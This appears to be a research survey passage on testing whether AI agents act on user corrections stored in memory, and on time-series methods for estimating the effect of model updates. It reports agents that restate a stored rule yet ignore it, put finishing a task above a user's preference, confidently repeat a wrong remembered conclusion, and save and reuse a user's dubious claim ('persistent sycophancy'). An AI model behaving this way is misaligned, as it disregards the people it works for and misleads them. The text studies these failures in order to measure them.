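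*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) studied memories that keep a wrong conclusion but drop the information behind it. In one example, a note records a total of $55 for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, when the correct total is $46. If the note keeps the prices and quantities, a model told that the pens were miscounted can work out the right total. If the note keeps only the $55, the model has nothing to calculate from. Adding unrelated text to the shorter note didn't help, so the problem was the missing content, not the note's length.

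Kwon tested eight models. When memory held only the wrong conclusion, four of them tended to repeat it confidently, though they declined to answer when memory was empty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models usually declined in both cases. Kwon then required every reply to fill in a fixed field with no "unknown" option. The models that had declined now gave the wrong value from memory 72 to 100 percent of the time, but never gave it when memory was empty. A harness update that removes the option to decline could therefore make an old memory harmful even if the model and the memory stay the same.

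## Experiments on whether user corrections change later behavior

A correction can fail at several steps. When a user tells a coding agent to stop exploring and make the fix, the agent has to recognize that the instruction is meant to last, store it with the right scope, retrieve it when it applies, and act on it. If the old behavior returns a week later, the user can tell that one of these steps failed, but usually not which one.

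### From correction to stored rule

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the steps separately in *TellOnce*. TellOnce is a layer added to a coding agent, and it turns corrections into written rules without changing the model's weights. Each rule records when it applies and any exceptions, and where possible includes a check that software or a language model can run on the agent's work.

The recognition test used 24 behaviors that users had repeatedly corrected, each phrased as an instruction in eight ways. Of the 192 instructions, 120 were meant to last, 48 applied only to the current task, and 24 left it unclear when they applied. The distinction often depends on a few words. "Be detailed this time" should not change a stored preference for short answers, while "from now on, be more detailed" should replace it. The system stored 113 of the 120 lasting instructions and none of the other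 72. For 105 of the 120 lasting instructions (87.5 percent), two judges agreed that the extracted rule had the right behavior, scope and trigger.

Retrieval gets less accurate as rules accumulate. With 47 rules in the library, the system found 93.3 percent of those relevant to a new task. With 497, it found 80.0 percent, and more of the rules it selected were irrelevant. Multiplying each figure by 87.5 percent gives 82 and 70 percent. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different test sets, but it suggests that about 18 to 30 percent of lasting corrections would be lost or garbled before the agent could follow them.

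Some corrections don't mention memory. *MindMemOS* (2026), which describes a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, separates requests to fix a stored memory from complaints about how the agent did a task. It sorts the complaints by whether they apply to the current task, to a particular kind of situation, or over the long term. A misclassified complaint could be forgotten after one session or affect unrelated work.

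### Remembered but not followed

Zhou and colleagues also built a diagnostic for the last step, acting on the correction. In 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months, they found 142 cases in which the agent had violated a correction. They turned 19 of these into test tasks, removed the preference from the prompt, and wrote 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its debug files. The agent's stored preferences came only from the remaining cases. A check passed only if the final answer or files followed the preference. The table shows average compliance across six models.

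| What the agent had | Compliance (percent) |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6 |
| Mem0, a general memory system, retrieving up to five memories | 42.5 |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0 |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0 |
| Relevant rules with explicit criteria, checked during the work | 70.1 |

The agents satisfied almost a third of the preferences without any rules, so good behavior after a correction doesn't prove that the agent learned from it. Mem0 added 10.9 points to this baseline, and putting every rule in the prompt added 23.4.

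The agents failed 45 percent of the checks even with every rule in the prompt, so storage and retrieval failures can't be the cause. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan but didn't follow it. Others treated the rule as less important than finishing the task. Asking an agent whether it remembers a correction is therefore a poor test of whether the correction worked.

The last condition changed how the rules were written and also added a checker, so either or both could have caused the rise from 54.0 to 70.1 percent. A later comparison suggests that checking matters. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference on 49.8 percent of questions when it had the selected rules as text, and on 34.7 percent when TellOnce also checked its work and requested revisions. The diagnostic's absolute rates are based on one person's preferences and could be quite different for someone else.

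### Freezing what the agent has learned

An agent that behaves well just after a correction may only be following the instruction in the same conversation. If the user keeps correcting it during a test, an agent that learns badly gets more help. Zhou and colleagues avoided both problems in their main experiment. The agent first worked through a set of learning tasks, during which a simulated user corrected it at most once per question. The researchers then froze its stored rules and gave it new tasks without corrections.

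The experiments used two benchmarks and three simulated users, each with their own preferences. ClawArena has 474 test questions on work scenarios whose files change from round to round, and the travel-planning part of MemoryArena has 415 questions. In a separate comparison with five real researchers, the simulation stepped in at 95 percent of the points where the researcher had made a correction, but it identified the researcher's preference only 67 percent of the time. Real corrections are probably messier than the ones these agents learned from.

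The next table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, no memory | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| ClawArena, all learned rules as text | 54.6 | 58.7 | 86.3 |
| ClawArena, TellOnce | 34.7 | 39.2 | 68.8 |
| Travel planning, no memory | 56.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 |
| Travel planning, all learned rules as text | 16.8 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
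| Travel planning, TellOnce | 13.6 | 12.6 | 14.5 |

The corrections clearly carried over to new tasks, but task scores hardly changed. Luna's ClawArena score was 77.4 percent without memory and 77.2 percent with TellOnce, so task success alone would not have revealed the change in behavior.

With the same method, the violation rate on ClawArena ranged from 34.7 percent for Luna to 68.8 percent for Haiku. On travel planning, the three models were within two percentage points of one another. The scoring rule may account for some of the ClawArena gap, because an answer counts as a violation if it breaks even one preference. If five preferences applied to every question, an agent that followed each one 92 percent of the time would have a violation rate of about 34 percent, and an agent that followed each one 79 percent of the time would have a rate of about 69 percent.

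The gap in violations between Luna and Haiku combines the effects of the model, the harness and the stored rules. Each model had built its own store from corrections of its own mistakes, and the GPT models ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while Haiku ran in Claude Code. The experiment therefore didn't test whether replacing Luna with Haiku would double an agent's violations.

The results still give an operator reason to doubt that old corrections will work as well under a new model. The new model may follow the same text less reliably, and it may also make new mistakes that the stored corrections don't address. Running it on a few tasks that the existing corrections cover would reveal the first problem, but finding the second requires a broader set of tasks.

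### Giving one model another's corrections

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a replacement of this kind in *Learning on the Job*. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Their agents handled 97 simulated bank-customer tasks four times each, with the model's weights frozen. In one condition, the agent received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and wrote a rule for next time. In another, it was told only whether it had succeeded. A control agent kept no memory. All the agents could search the bank's policy documents.

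Over the four attempts, Mistral Large succeeded 6.4 percent of the time without memory, 10.3 percent with verdicts alone and 17.0 percent with corrections. For Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised success from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. An agent can therefore learn from the kind of feedback many deployments already produce, without any change to its weights.

However, these corrections contained the answer to a task that was then repeated. Gains on new tasks can be much smaller. Zhou and colleagues had TellOnce learn rules from feedback on 60 coding tasks, then tested it on 49 others. On the first attempt at each task, Luna's average quality score was 38.2 with the rules and 36.4 without them. Sol's was 38.6 with and 37.0 without.

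*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) reported a larger gain on a mixed series of 12 open-ended tasks, mostly writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with feedback saved in memory files and 0.52 without. A language model used the same rubrics to give the feedback and score the work. The agent was therefore learning to meet the grader's criteria, which is useful if the grader resembles the user, but the higher score is weaker evidence that the work improved in other ways.

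Tablan and colleagues tested transfer between two models by freezing the store that each had built from corrections and giving it to the other. The table shows success rates in percent.

| | No memory | Own store, fourth attempt | Other model's frozen store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 23.7 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | 49.5 | 31.4 |

Mistral's corrections raised its own success rate by about 17 percentage points by the fourth attempt, but raised Sonnet's by only 6.6. The smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that Sonnet ignored the corrections, because many of them were redundant for it. Of the 32 tasks Mistral had solved at least once while learning from corrections, Sonnet could already solve 25 at least occasionally without memory.

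An operator can distinguish redundant corrections from ignored ones by running the new model with and without the old store. The agent behaves well both times if the correction is redundant, and badly both times if the new model ignores it. The correction's effect is roughly zero in either case, so the size of the effect alone can't distinguish them.

### Taking a correction back

Users can also be wrong. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save a user's dubious claim and rely on it in a later chat. They call this persistent sycophancy. In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never correct. When the user asks in a new chat for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent tells the clients to catalog and keep everything.

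The researchers ran their 1,600-task benchmark on 16 models in two personal-agent harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. The second chat starts in a fresh session, so only the agent's notes carry over. The agents relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs where they had saved it and 35.6 percent where they had not. Agents may be more likely to save claims they would have accepted anyway, but a gap of 28.4 points remained when the researchers compared runs of the same task.

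How the user phrased the claim strongly affected whether the agent saved it. OpenClaw saved 77 percent of claims phrased as a procedure for future tasks and only 7 percent of those phrased as an opinion. In 38.8 percent of all runs, it recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled preference.

The researchers then tried to undo the damage, using one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows the failure rate (%) for each kind of correction, after two messages, on follow-up questions in the same domain as the claim.

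| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| The agent is to treat every note as unverified | 27.8 | 29.4 |

Asking for an edit to the note worked better than a spoken retraction, by 3.3 points in one harness and 3.5 in the other. Each difference is close to what chance could produce, so the agreement between the harnesses is better evidence than either difference alone.

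About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after the edits. Yet the failure rate across all tasks in Hermes-Agent fell from 35.3 to 29.9 percent, about the same as in runs that had never saved the claim (30.0 percent).

Deletion can explain only a small part of this. MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in 22.8 percent of Hermes-Agent runs. For the overall rate to be 35.3 percent, those runs must have failed about 53 percent of the time, or 23 points more often than the rest. Deleting a quarter of the notes would therefore lower the overall rate by

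0.228 × 0.248 × 23 ≈ 1.3 points

The actual fall was 5.4 points. The most likely explanation is that many of the remaining notes had changed in meaning. The benchmark counts a claim as saved if a note contains matching content, so a note that "the user no longer believes decluttering is destructive" still counts. Treating every note as unverified worked best and required no deletions, which fits this explanation. The correction may also have left a new note that made the agent more careful in general. Counting failures separately for deleted, reworded and untouched notes would help distinguish these explanations.

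In a real agent, too, finding the old claim in memory doesn't show that a correction failed, so an investigator has to read the whole note and then test what the agent does with it.

### Regression to the mean

Users tend to correct an agent just after it has behaved unusually badly. Its next few tasks will probably go better even if it ignores the correction, because part of the bad result was chance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If an agent's average is m and it has just scored x, a simple forecast for the next task is

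expected next score = m + r(x − m)

where r is the correlation between one task and the next. Suppose a coding agent usually reads eight files before its first edit but read 14 on the task that made its user complain. If r is 0.3, the forecast for the next task is 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 9.8 files. The user would see a drop of about four files and could easily credit the correction.

The bank-customer experiment shows the effect in real data. Without memory, Sonnet 5 solved 22 tasks on the first attempt and 24 on the second, so its overall performance hardly changed. But it solved 9 (12 percent) of the 75 tasks it had failed the first time. Someone who tracked only those 75 tasks would have seen an improvement, even though the agent had no memory of its first attempt.

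In the condition with corrections, Sonnet failed 71 tasks on the first attempt and then solved 16 of them (23 percent) on the second. About half of that recovery would have been expected without corrections. The remaining difference of 10.5 points has a margin of error of about 12, so the second attempt alone doesn't show that the corrections worked. The evidence from all four attempts is much stronger, with an average gain of 14.9 points and a 95 percent interval from 8.8 to 21.1.

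An easy precaution is to compare later behavior with the agent's usual level instead of with the task that prompted the complaint. If an agent that usually reads eight files reads 14 on one task and the user complains, regression to the mean can explain a return toward eight, but not a lasting drop to four. This comparison still fails if the usual level was already changing, or if an update arrived in the same week as the complaint.

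Randomizing when corrections take effect separates their effect from model updates and from the improvement that would follow unusually bad behavior anyway. The harness saves each correction and randomly assigns it to take effect either in the next session or after a delay of, say, ten tasks. Corrections in both groups follow equally bad behavior, and an update is equally likely to affect either group, so the difference between the groups during those ten tasks estimates the effect of the correction. If the average falls from 14 files to 6 with immediate corrections and from 14 to 9 with delayed ones, the corrections account for a drop of three files, not the eight suggested by a before-and-after comparison.

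The delay works only if the harness also starts a new session, because otherwise the agent could still read the correction in the conversation. Some users will repeat the correction during the delay. The analyst should keep those cases in their original group, because moving them would make the groups differ in how persistent the users were. The experiment shouldn't delay corrections about safety, privacy or lost data, so its results won't cover them.

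One user may not make enough corrections to measure their effect. If the number of files the agent reads per task has a standard deviation of three, and the analyst counts one later task per correction, each group needs about 70 corrections to measure the effect to within one file. Averaging over several later tasks reduces that number, as does pooling many users. An operator with few corrections can instead test each one like any other stored memory, by running the same tasks with and without it. Reruns don't make any user wait, but they can't reproduce how the user would have responded along the way.

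## Interrupted time series: estimating the effect of a dated change

An interrupted time series compares measurements taken after a dated event with the earlier trend, extended past that date. It is useful when an operator can't rerun tasks because the agent's old state is gone, and didn't plan ahead to randomize the change. Often the operator has only a weekly record of what the agent did and the date of an update. Public health researchers use this design to evaluate interventions that start for everyone at once, such as a new law. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, describe it as arguably the "next best" approach when randomization is impossible.

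### Segmented regression

Suppose a coding agent starts at 6.0 file reads per edit, and the figure falls by 0.2 a week, perhaps because its user keeps asking it to explore less. After eight weeks, an update lowers the figure by a further 1.0 without changing the trend. The average is 5.3 over the eight weeks before the update and 2.7 over the eight weeks after it. The update caused only 1.0 of this 2.6 drop, because the existing trend would have lowered the average by 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 without the update.

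Segmented regression separates the two parts by fitting one line before the event and another after it:

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D(t) + β₃(t − t₀)D(t) + error

Here Y(t) is the number of reads per edit in week t, and t₀ = 8 is the week of the update. D(t) is 0 before the update and 1 from then on.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Level at the start | 6.0 |
| β₁ | Weekly change under the old trend | −0.2 |
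| β₂ | Jump in level at the update | −1.0 |
| β₃ | Change in the weekly trend after the update | 0 |

If the update had also made the decline 0.1 a week steeper, its effect would depend on the date. The effect in week t is β₂ + β₃(t − t₀), which would be −1.0 in week 8 and −1.7 in week 15.

If the last term did not subtract t₀, β₂ would be the gap between the two lines at week 0, long before the update. In the version with the steeper decline, β₂ would then be −0.2 instead of −1.0. The equation in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), could lead readers to misinterpret the coefficients. Their *Corrigendum* (2020) gives the form used here.

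Estimating the old trend makes the estimate of the level change less precise. With eight weeks on each side, its standard error is about twice that of a simple difference in means. If the weekly figures typically lie about 0.3 from the fitted lines, the margin of error is about 0.7 instead of 0.3. An effect of 1.0 would still be distinguishable from zero, but one of 0.5 would not.

The old trend also can't continue forever, because an agent falling by 0.2 reads per edit each week would reach zero in week 30. Taking the logarithm of a count before fitting the lines avoids negative values, because the trend then becomes a constant percentage change. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses this method to study how many new software packages developers create.

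The equation also assumes a particular shape of effect. New model weights might produce an immediate step, while a change in how the agent writes its memory might have no effect on the first day and a growing effect as new notes accumulate. Lopez Bernal and colleagues write that proposing the shape before the analysis is essential but often omitted. An analyst who tries several shapes and reports the one with the most impressive result will too often find an effect where there is none.

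### Autocorrelation

If an agent reads unusually many files one day, it will often do so the next day too, for example because its user is still working in the same unfamiliar repository. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. Ordinary regression treats each day as fresh evidence, so it usually gives margins of error that are too narrow. If each day's deviation from the trend is on average ρ times the previous day's, n days tell an analyst about as much about the average as this number of independent days:

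effective n = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The next table applies this approximation to 56 days on each side of an update. The last column gives the approximate false-alarm rate if the analyst aims for a rate of 5 percent but ignores the autocorrelation when comparing the two averages.

| ρ | Effective number of days | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 26% |
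| 0.8 | 6 | About 50% |

Moving from weekly to daily figures therefore adds much less information than seven times as many points would suggest.

A common remedy is to test for autocorrelation and then widen the margins of error. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures*, a study of chickenpox in a Chinese city, found strong autocorrelation in monthly case rates and then used Newey–West standard errors, which allow for correlation between nearby months. Other corrections exist, and *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods on 190 published series. It is safest to choose a method before seeing the results, and none of them can make up for having only a handful of data points.

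Taking more measurements within each period doesn't help much if the measurements in a period shift together. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed Zara, an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruiting company micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks from March to August 2026. To estimate the change around an April release, the researchers compared the two batches before it with the two after. The p-value was 0.008 when they treated every recording as independent, but 0.29 when they allowed for correlation within batches. They concluded that four batches were too few for a reliable test.

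### Forecasting a drifting level

A straight line is a strict assumption about what would have happened without the update. Bayesian structural time series models relax it by combining parts such as a level that drifts over time, a slope, a weekly pattern and the influence of control series. The analyst fits the model to data from before the update and forecasts the period after it. The estimated effect is the difference between the observed values and the forecast, with a range that reflects the forecast's uncertainty.

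The simplest building block is the local-level model:

observed value = level + noise

next level = current level + random step

The larger the random steps, the faster a forecast's uncertainty grows. Zhang and Esposito fitted this model, without its Bayesian part, to Zara's scores by maximum likelihood. They let the level jump freely at the company's own releases, so the random steps covered only movement that the company's records didn't explain. The forecast's standard deviation, in units of the score's standard deviation, was 0.18 after four weeks and 0.30 after twelve. It reached 0.20, the size of the largest change around any release, after about five weeks.

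That figure is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 21 weeks. The model also assumes many small steps, whereas much of the unexplained movement in Zara's overall score came from one jump in late May. Still, the calculation helps an operator estimate how long an old baseline remains informative. An update three months after the last measurement would have to cause a large change to be detectable.

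### Time series studies of AI releases

Most time series studies of AI releases measure what people wrote afterward rather than how a model behaved. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (Brogly and McElroy, 2025) analyzed 451 million headlines and links from news websites. It tracked 175 grammatical features, such as pronoun frequency, on 708 days between September 2016 and June 2023, and tested whether each feature's trend changed after the release of ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot.

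The researchers also tested the dates of earlier models and found apparent effects there too. Some features changed after December 2021, when DeepMind announced Gopher. To the researchers' knowledge, Gopher never had a public web interface, so it is very unlikely to have changed how news sites wrote their headlines. The researchers discarded 91 features that had also changed after earlier models, which left 13 that they linked to ChatGPT or Copilot.

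Even those 13 are weak evidence. Testing 175 features at the 5 percent level would produce about nine false positives per release date, and probably more here, because the researchers didn't correct for autocorrelation. They also seem to have marked seven of the 13 as significant after GPT-3 or Gopher, which would leave only six.

Gopher's announcement served as a placebo date, one on which nothing relevant happened. An estimated effect on such a date often means the old trend was curved. If a series accelerates gradually, a line fitted after almost any date will be steeper than a line fitted before it.

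In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) used placebo dates more systematically. They fitted segmented regressions to monthly averages from 638,937 scientific preprints, with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the break, and used Newey–West standard errors. After the release, the trend shifted toward longer words and less deeply nested sentences. They repeated the analysis for selected features with placebo breaks in January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. The table shows the estimated change in trend for abstracts on artificial intelligence, in standard deviations per year.

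| Feature | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of "across" | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.19 | 4.80 | 6.10 |
| Syllables per word | 2.80 | 2.77 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 4.15 |
| Frequency of em dashes | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 2.35 |

The real date, November 2022, gave the largest change in 19 of the 20 comparisons across four fields. But the placebo dates also gave large changes, so an analyst who had tested only the real date would have overstated how unusual its change was. If the real date and the four placebo dates were all equally likely to give the largest change, the real one would do so by chance one time in five. The 20 comparisons share the same dates and many of the same writers, so they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.

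The estimates also tend to grow as the placebo date approaches 2022. The change may have been building for years, or the method may have produced the pattern. If a regression with a break in 2021 includes the months after November 2022, the real change affects the slope of the line fitted after the break. Hubarava and Ineichen don't report whether they removed those months. Placebo tests on an agent's log should use only data from before the real event.

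The study also shows why the assumed shape of the change matters. The word "delve" became much more common and then declined, and a regression that looked for a lasting change in trend gave a negative, non-significant estimate. The researchers therefore also extended the old trend through 2023 and 2024 and averaged the gap between that trend and the observed values, which can capture a temporary rise.

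*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community whose members discuss romantic relationships with chatbots. It used OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 as the break date. Discussion of model changes jumped after the release, while posts sharing pictures and other creative work fell. The language had been growing slightly more positive before the release, but it grew more negative afterward.

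The jump in discussion of model changes is convincing, since the release was the obvious topic. The change in mood is less certain because of how the researchers collected the posts. Between October and December 2025, they downloaded up to 1,000 of the highest-rated posts and 1,000 of the newest, then added more from the same users. The newest posts probably came mostly from after the release, so the earlier months may contain a larger share of popular posts. The series also measures how people felt about their companions, so it can't show how much the companions' replies changed.

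### Simultaneous changes

A regression can estimate separate effects for several events if their dates are far enough apart. The chickenpox study estimated one effect for a second vaccine dose introduced in July 2014 and another for public health measures that began in January 2020. An agent's changes often come much closer together. If a memory clean-up runs on Wednesday and an update arrives on Thursday, the regression terms for the two events are identical in weekly data, so their effects can't be separated. In daily data the terms differ only on Wednesday, so separating the effects depends on that one day's data.

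Other changes may not appear in the operator's records. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that the releases changed the instructions sent to the model, often without documenting the reasons. Sometimes even the provider can't separate the causes. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a company that tests many changes to its search-ranking system together in a single online experiment, so it can't measure the effect of each one on live traffic.

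A control series helps if it shares the other influences but not the update. Suppose similar agents that stayed on the old model went from 5.3 to 3.7 reads per edit over the same 16 weeks, while the updated agent went from 5.3 to 2.7. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(2.7 − 5.3) − (3.7 − 5.3) = −2.6 + 1.6 = −1.0

Subtracting the change in a group that didn't get the update from the change in the group that did estimates the update's effect. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, which is more believable if they changed by similar amounts beforehand. It doesn't assume that the old trend was straight.

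The choice of control determines which influences cancel out. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied developers who switched to newer models in Claude Code. A quality problem in the harness from April 16 to 20, 2026, overlapped with the period after Claude Opus 4.7's release. The problem also affected Opus 4.6, so developers who stayed on 4.6 could serve as a control for it, but developers on a product that didn't use Claude Code could not. Suitable controls can be scarce, and for three of the upgrades Hua had only 17 to 27 developers who had not switched.

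In their study of Zara, Zhang and Esposito compared two kinds of support ticket on the same dashboard. Tickets about interviews rose by about 4 percent a month between May and September 2026, but tickets about other technical issues grew faster, so the ratio of interview tickets to technical ones fell by about 10 percent a month. The rise in interview tickets alone might suggest that the agent was getting worse. Using the technical tickets as a control accounts for changes that affected the whole dashboard, but it would not account for a new group of job candidates who were more or less inclined to complain about an interview.

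### Gradual rollouts

An update may reach users over several weeks. Suppose the update in the worked example reaches 25 percent of requests in week 8, 50 percent in week 9, 75 percent in week 10 and all requests from week 11. A regression that assumes the full change happened in week 8 gives a jump of only −0.46, followed by a further decline of 0.10 a week. The operator might conclude that the agent was still getting worse, when the update had already had its full effect by week 11.

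Leaving out weeks 8 to 10 gives the correct level change of −1.0 and no change in trend. If the operator knows what share of requests went to the new version each week, replacing the 0 or 1 in D(t) with that share also works and keeps the data from those weeks.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) excluded a much longer period, the 26 weeks when the petition website Change.org was testing an AI writing tool, because the researchers didn't know which users had access. They compared the 65 weeks before the test with the 11 weeks after the full launch in the United States, Britain and Canada, using Australia, which didn't yet have the tool, as the control. The typical petition grew by about 54 words, or 49 percent, but the share that received a comment did not increase.

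Excluding 26 weeks makes the comparison cleaner, but the countries could have diverged for another reason during that time. The researchers checked that the countries had followed similar trends before the tool appeared, and they obtained consistent results with New Zealand and India as additional controls.

### Changes in tasks, users or measurement

An agent's average number of reads per edit can fall while its behavior on every kind of task stays the same. For example, an agent might make 6 reads per edit on large features and 2 on small fixes. If small fixes rise from 25 to 50 percent of edits, the average falls from 5 to 4. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) points out that better models lead developers to delegate different tasks. An update can therefore change the mix of tasks as well as how the agent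 does them.

An operator can calculate the average separately for each kind of task and then combine the averages using the old proportions. In the example, this gives 5 both before and after. Canary tasks, which stay the same throughout, also remove the problem, but they cover only a small part of the agent's real work. Hua compared results within the same developer and repository, because the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that developers made in their own repositories rose from 64.3 to 74.5 percent after they switched models.

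The measuring instrument can change too. In Zara's case, a second reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. Between May 9 and August 10, the raw average rose by 0.13 standard deviations, but Zhang and Esposito estimated a rise of 0.48 after adjusting for who had scored each interview. Most of the estimated improvement was missing from the raw average because the stricter second reviewer was doing about half the scoring.

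They could separate the reviewers' effect on the scores from the agent's because the first reviewer scored part of every batch. Her scores alone also trended upward. If she had left on the day the second reviewer arrived, they could not have told the two explanations apart. The same problem arises when an operator replaces a judge model or when a harness release changes what counts as a file read. Scoring some stored runs with both the old and new instruments measures the difference directly.

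Detection rules for public data can break in a similar way. According to Robbes and colleagues, Claude Code's workflow did not include pull requests until late September 2025. A time series of its pull requests would jump then even if developers used the agent as much as before.

### Break dates chosen after seeing the data

If an operator notices a drop in a plotted series and then searches the changelog for an event near it, they will usually find one. An ordinary significance test at the date of the drop is misleading because the operator chose that date for its unusual values. As with repeated API checks, each extra date the operator considers adds another chance of a false alarm.

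If an independent record gives the date of the change, there is no need to search the data for it. In the 2024 election study, for example, OpenAI had announced the new GPT-4o snapshot before the step in the model's answers appeared. Without such a record, tests for an unknown break date set a higher threshold to allow for the search, but they need a reasonably long series. Zhang and Esposito calculated the statistic for such a test on Zara's scores but used it only to locate the largest shift, because the standard thresholds don't apply to 14 estimated points.

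Another check is to move the break date a little and see how much the estimates change. *The Customer Is the Builder* shifts its date for the arrival of coding agents by up to six months in either direction. As the paper acknowledges, this check identifies neither the date nor the cause of a change.

In a placebo test on an agent, the real date must show a larger effect than 19 placebo dates to be significant at the 5 percent level by rank alone. If each test uses eight weeks on either side of its date and the periods don't overlap, the 19 placebo tests require almost six years of data. An operator with many similar accounts can instead test the same date on accounts that didn't receive the update.

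### Reversals and staggered rollouts

A change that someone later undoes gives stronger evidence than one that stays in place. If the update caused the drop in file reads, restoring the old model should bring the reads back, and an unrelated cause would have to start and stop on the same dates to produce the same pattern. But if the agent has memory, notes written under the new model may sustain the new behavior after the operator restores the old model.

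Hua studied the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A US export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after its release, and access returned on July 1. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The 297 developers named Fable 5 in 82.3 percent of their pull requests before the withdrawal, 0.9 percent during it and 26.9 percent after access returned.

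The share of pull requests that developers merged (added to the project) within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95 percent interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua left out the days just after each switch, since pull requests from those days might contain code that an earlier model had written. A placebo comparison of two periods without Fable 5, the weeks before its release and the withdrawal period, gave a difference of −2.6 points (interval −6.2 to 1.1). That difference is consistent with zero, but it is larger in magnitude than the main estimate, so the design can't reliably detect a change of one or two points.

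The result is also weak evidence of how the models behaved. Developers were already merging more than 90 percent of these pull requests, and in a sample of 2,019, the pull request's own author did 95 percent of the merges. Fable 5 might have read twice as many files as Opus 4.8 without affecting the result. A log of the agent's actions during the same three weeks would have been far more informative.

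A staggered rollout updates accounts on different dates, so those still waiting serve as controls for those already updated. Change.org chose its countries for its own reasons, but an operator can assign the dates at random. A news event, a holiday or a change in the logging software then affects both groups alike. This comparison requires that the accounts not share a memory, because otherwise the first group's update could influence the second.

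*Wink* (2026) divided live traffic at random between two versions of a coding agent at the same time. One version received a correction whenever software detected misbehavior, while the other only had its misbehavior recorded. The software found misbehavior in 15.14 percent of 4,168 checks with corrections and 18.61 percent of 3,864 checks without them.

The p-value was about 0.00003, but the test treated all the checks as independent. They came from only 1,470 runs, and checks within a run probably give similar results. If every check in a run gave the same result, the margin of error would be about 3.8 points, slightly more than the difference of 3.5. The actual margin probably lies between that extreme and the margin for fully independent checks. Randomization removes the problem of simultaneous changes, but the analyst still has to count the independent observations correctly.

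### Studies of agents' own behavior

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used segmented regression to analyze a deployed agent's own actions around a dated update. Existing studies mostly compare averages before and after the update.

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) compared 101 runs of an agent from March 27 to 30, 2026, with 246 runs after the introduction of Governor, a component that intervenes when the agent's behavior triggers a rule. Four days are too few to estimate a trend, and two of these fell on a weekend. The study acknowledges that the tasks, the user's habits and other parts of the system may also have changed.

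On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, every agent downloads a file of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and follows it. *Form Without Function* (2026) used archived copies to date six changes to the site's instruction files and, for most of them, compared the agents' activity in the seven days before and after. After a February 8 change that limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, actions fell by 88 percent, which is too much to attribute to an ordinary trend. Smaller effects are harder to interpret because other changes took place on January 31 and February 5, and the seven-day windows overlap.

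The study of Zara comes closest to the full design. It has five months of data, a dated record of the company's releases, a control series and a placebo date. Around the company's release on April 12, the adjusted overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations. Around the placebo date, April 23, when the vendor launched a new model that Zara didn't use, it rose by only 0.02. The rate of critical failures, such as dropped sessions, rose by similar amounts around both dates (4.7 percentage points for the release and 4.0 for the vendor's launch), but the two comparisons shared some batches.

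The largest shift in the overall score came in late May, seven weeks after the company's last production release. Zhang and Esposito consider three explanations: a delayed effect of the April release, a change that reached production without appearing in the code repository, and a different mix of candidates. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17 to 27 percent between March and May, but the recordings had no information about the job, so the researchers couldn't adjust for the change in mix.

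## Real incidents reconstructed from user logs and provider investigations

In early 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become careless and forgetful. One user published counts of the agent's actions over two months, and Anthropic later gave the dates of three changes that had made the agent worse, so outsiders can compare the two. The changes may explain part of the decline in that user's logs, but about half of that decline came before the first change.

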